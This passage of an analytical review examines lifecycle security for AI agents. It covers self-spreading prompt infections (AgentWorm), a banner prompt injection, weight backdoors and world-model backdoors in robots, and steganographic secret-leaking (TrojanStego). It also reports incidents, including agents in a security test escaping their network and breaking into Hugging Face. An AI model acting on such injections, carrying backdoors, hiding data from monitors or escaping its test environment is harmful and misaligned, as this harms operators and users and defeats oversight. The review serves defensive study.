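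Testing each kind of agent separately can also miss the danger of an infection spreading across both kinds. Matsuoka gives an example with invented numbers. An infected networked agent infects an average of 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones before someone removes it. An infected isolated agent infects 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 other isolated ones. The infection would die out within either kind alone, because each agent infects fewer than one other of its own kind on average.

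However, the infection can also pass from a networked agent to isolated ones and back. Counting these detours, one infected networked agent leads to

$$
0.75 + \frac{0.40 \times 0.55}{1 - 0.45} = 1.15
$$

new infected networked agents. The division accounts for isolated agents that infect each other before passing the attack back. Since 1.15 is greater than 1, the infection is expected to grow. In the example, isolating messages, checking imports and removing infected agents faster lowers the four numbers to 0.35, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. The same sum is then about 0.36, and the infection dies out even though some messages still get through.

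Blocking only the harmful action can leave such an infection in place. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), as described by Matsuoka, tested a self-spreading message on agents in the OpenClaw harness. Filtering the agents' commands could stop the immediate damage while the rule stayed in their startup files and spread to other agents, one of which might have more permissions. Running the agents in disposable sandboxes stopped the whole chain in the tests, but none of the 82 public configurations the team could check had this protection switched on.

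### Where a failure begins and where it shows

Defenders can block an attack route without knowing when the attack began, but they usually need to know this to repair the system. Two frameworks from 2026 focus on the timing of attacks.

The May framework by Chen and colleagues covers agents that operate a computer. It divides an agent's life into four stages: creation, which includes training; deployment, which connects the agent to tools and permissions; operation; and maintenance, which covers changes after release. The team assigns a failure to the earliest stage at which someone introduced the problem or could still have limited it.

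In one example, a user asks an agent to download one invoice. A malicious banner on the page contains an instruction to export the full session history, and the agent has broad permission to upload files without approval. The failure appears during operation, when the agent uploads the history, but the permission was set at deployment. Better detection of malicious banners might stop this attack, but a narrower permission would stop the upload even if the agent misunderstood the page for some other reason.

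A weight backdoor can have an even longer gap between its origin and its effect. A poisoned sample introduced during the creation stage may cause an agent to click the wrong button during operation. Investigators who examine only that session may blame a confusing screen and leave the backdoor in place.

The framework also links symptoms to likely stages. When behaviour changes suddenly after an update, Chen and colleagues recommend checking what changed in the model and its extensions. This is a sensible place to start, but a date trigger that happened to activate in the same week would produce the same symptom. They present the framework as an aid to diagnosis rather than a causal model, so investigators can use a symptom to decide where to look first but need other evidence to confirm the stage.

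Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, extend the idea to robots and vehicles. Their July framework concerns systems with a world model, a learned component that predicts what will happen after each possible action. They follow a backdoor through five phases:

1. Implantation: an attacker poisons the demonstrations used for training.
2. Dormancy: the backdoor survives training and the system passes ordinary tests.
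3. Activation: an object or situation acts as the trigger.
4. Expression: the world model makes a false prediction, or the robot takes a harmful action.
5. Reinforcement: the system stores the result as normal experience.

The failure can therefore begin to show before the robot moves. For instance, the world model might predict a clear path where there is an obstacle, and a safety checker that relies on the same prediction would approve the move. To catch such cases, Liu and colleagues recommend recording the prediction, the checker's decision and the actual outcome for every attacked run. Researchers could then measure how often actions the system predicted to be safe turned out to be unsafe.

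Through reinforcement, the effect of one attack can also become the source of the next. If the robot learns from the stored run, replacing the original poisoned demonstrations will not undo all of the attack's effects. Lin and colleagues describe a similar problem in agent memory, where the poisoned page may be long gone by the time the agent acts on what it remembers from it.

Each condition in Matsuoka's model is either true or false, so an analyst can prove that a set of controls blocks every listed route, but the proof does not show when someone could have noticed the attack. The two frameworks for computer-use agents and robots are more useful for working out when an attack could be noticed, but they do not prove that the recommended controls block every route.

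### Little testing of complete chains

A serious objection to lifecycle models is that they are much broader than the evidence behind them. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 pairs in which a source linked a specific safeguard to a specific attack. Researchers had directly tested only 278 of these pairs, and the protection was strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139. Direct tests therefore found strong protection in about 5% of the 660 pairs.

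Tests that cover a complete lifecycle are also lacking. Lin and colleagues found no benchmark that covers all six phases of agent memory, from writing an entry to removing it. Liu and colleagues found none that covers the whole lifecycle of embodied AI, and no reusable security benchmark for the training and prediction stages.

Some experiments cover several stages. Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor from pretraining data to a finished command-line agent, and Zhan and colleagues followed one through a coding agent's later training. *MemSecBench* followed poisoned memories from writing to clean-up. Researchers can therefore test long parts of a chain, but none of these experiments covers damage across a group of agents and the recovery afterwards.

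Matsuoka proposes a more direct test of the cut sets. Researchers would make one control absolute, for instance by leaving the agents no files they can change, and then let attackers try to get around it by combining tools. If the attackers still caused the damage while the control worked as specified, the model would be missing a route. This test would be more useful than another broad list of threats because it could prove the model wrong.

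### Why separate success rates do not multiply

Without tests of the full chain, an analyst may estimate its success rate by combining published results. Suppose attackers plant a backdoor in 80% of models in one experiment, 60% of backdoors survive later training in another, and 50% of triggers lead to harm in a third. Multiplying these rates gives 24%.

That calculation assumes that each rate still holds after the earlier steps have succeeded. The third experiment may have used stronger backdoors than the ones that survive training, or a harness with more permissions. Even if all three rates came from the same population of systems, knowing only the separate rates would leave a wide range:

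$$
\max(0,\; 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 - 2) \;\le\; P(\text{all three}) \;\le\; \min(0.8,\; 0.6,\; 0.5).
$$

The chance of all three happening could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. With different models and harnesses, even this range may not apply. Multiplying the rates is valid when each one is measured on the cases that passed the previous step, which requires following the same cases through every step.

Matsuoka therefore treats the conditions as yes-or-no statements and gives no overall probability. Matsuoka is similarly cautious about the strength of evidence, which the paper sorts into four levels: controlled experiments (A), observations of real systems or released products (B), confirmed incidents (C) and hypotheses (D). Evidence for each step shows that the step is feasible, but several confirmed incidents, each covering a different part of the chain, do not amount to a confirmed incident of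 the whole chain.

### The search for real cases

Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case of the full chain, though several incidents contained parts of it. Matsuoka also found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any publicly released model.

| Incident | What happened | Why it was not the full chain |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | An attacker put an instruction to delete files and cloud resources into an official release of a coding assistant | A syntax error stopped it from running |
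| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | Malware copied itself through 796 software packages and could wipe a user's home directory | It spread as ordinary program code, without a model |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | Malware in about 323 packages added commands to the startup settings of coding agents | It spread as ordinary code and stole credentials |
| OpenAI test agents, July 2026 | Agents in a security test escaped their test network and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | There was no hidden rule or trigger |

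The Amazon case came close in one respect, because a trusted release delivered a destructive instruction to users. The attacker's programming mistake prevented the damage, so the outcome is poor evidence that the product's safeguards would have prevented it.

A later case is structured more like a backdoor. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported on 27 November that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face had found five malicious models. GGUF is a common file format for models that people run on their own computers. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a program for remotely controlling Windows computers at the end of GGUF files. The attacker later changed the chat template, the text formatting that the software applies to every prompt, so that the model would print a command to unpack the program.

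The attacker thus planted something first and armed it later, but the hidden parts were in the file and its template, not in the learned weights. An audit of the weights alone would have missed both. The five models were downloaded 2,428 times in total, but that does not mean 2,428 computers were infected, because printing a command does not run it. The report is evidence of a real multi-stage attack, but not of destruction across a large group of agents.

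### Whether one strong limit is enough

If removing any one of six conditions stops every route, an owner might skip most of the analysis and strictly limit what agents can do. This reasoning is largely right for a clearly defined harm. If no agent can change the backups, a company can restore its files without finding every hidden rule. Matsuoka also prefers outside limits on actions over trying to prove that a model is trustworthy.

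It is hard to make the limit cover everything that matters. *AGATE* (2026) describes the harness as the natural place to enforce limits, because the actions a model proposes must pass through it to affect the computer. But the harness may check only the start of a process. For example, it might allow an agent to save a file without checking whether another program will later run it. Steps that are each permitted can also be harmful together, such as reading a private file and then forwarding a message.

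A restriction that prevents one harm may not prevent another. An agent without permission to delete files can still put secrets into its answers. Matsuoka cites *TrojanStego*, in which Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide 32-bit secrets in ordinary-looking text, which a receiver could recover with 87% accuracy. Although 32 bits per message is very little data, it could be enough to leak a short code from a system whose tool calls are all controlled.

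Strict limits can also make an agent less useful. CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data from controlling an agent's actions, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test while keeping its security guarantee.

A single limit can therefore be enough, but the owner needs to know which harm it prevents and whether every action passes through it. The owner can find this out with a short lifecycle analysis, without searching for every possible trigger.

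### How the two approaches compare

| | Single-stage audit | Lifecycle analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One place where a backdoor may hide or act | Every route on the analyst's list |
| Cost | Usually one tool and one team | An inventory of the whole system, with updates after changes |
| Measurability | Detection and false-alarm rates | Open or blocked routes, with tests of each control |
| Responsibility | Usually the party in charge of that stage | Several suppliers and the operator |

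Lifecycle analysis covers more stages than a single audit, but it can still miss a route for the backdoor. If analysts forget to include a plugin, for example, they can overlook a problem that a good audit of that plugin might find. The two approaches work best together when the analysis shows which gaps matter and audits supply evidence about them. For the networked group, testing who can write to the shared memory would be more useful than scanning clean weights again.

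Following a backdoor across all stages is likely to take more work than auditing one, although none of these frameworks includes a measurement of how much. Matsuoka recommends recording the exact version of the model, adapters, prompt templates, harness, plugins, tool descriptions and approved memory, and treating any change as a new release for security purposes. A small company may find this excessive for a chat-only model. It is easier to justify for agents with access to cloud accounts, where a simple permission check could also remove several attack routes with little effort.

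Audits are easier to measure because researchers can run a detector on known good and bad models and publish its error rates. An analyst who marks a route as blocked has to judge what each control covers, and people often disagree about this. When two coders for Truong-Le and colleagues independently classified the same safeguards, they agreed on which part of the system each one acted on in only 41% of cases. Testing whether a control stops an action would make the result depend less on such judgements.

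Recovery is especially hard to assess because so few safeguards support it. Of the 452 safeguards in that review, 247 were meant to prevent attacks and 141 to detect them. Only 14 repaired a compromised system, and two supported recovery after an incident.

Responsibility is easier to assign when auditing one stage, because a data supplier can answer for its dataset and a model developer for its training. Across all stages, the person who plants the backdoor, the person who triggers it and the company that gives the agent too much authority may be unconnected. The operator usually cannot inspect the original training data, but it can control the agent's permissions, which files it can reach and the backups. The operator remains responsible for these controls even after a supplier's clean audit, as does a supplier for releasing a backdoored model, whatever limits the operator sets.
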